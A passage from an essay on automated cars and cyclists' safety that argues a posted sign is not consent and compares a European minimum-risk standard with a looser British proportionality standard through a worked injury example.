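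A sign reading "automated cars here may pass at 1.5 metres" would inform cyclists, but it wouldn't mean they had consented. Someone who takes a longer route to avoid the cars gives up time for other people's convenience, and someone who needs that road to get to work has no real choice. Cyclists have never consented to the habits of human drivers either. They put up with those habits under traffic laws that a legislature passed partly to protect cyclists and can amend.

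The same kind of protection could cover automated cars. A legislature can set a minimum that no company's ranking may undercut, after hearing from the people who bear the risk. The European experts propose, as such a minimum, that automated cars put no category of road user at higher risk than conventional driving does. The British draft sets a looser standard, under which cars should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users".

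In the earlier example, a town's total injuries fall from 100 to 60, but injuries to cyclists rise from 20 to 25. Assuming that people cycle as much as before, the cars would fail the European test. Under the British wording, a minister could decide that five more injured cyclists were proportionate, given 45 fewer injuries to everyone else. The cyclists would then at least know who made the decision and could demand the reasons.
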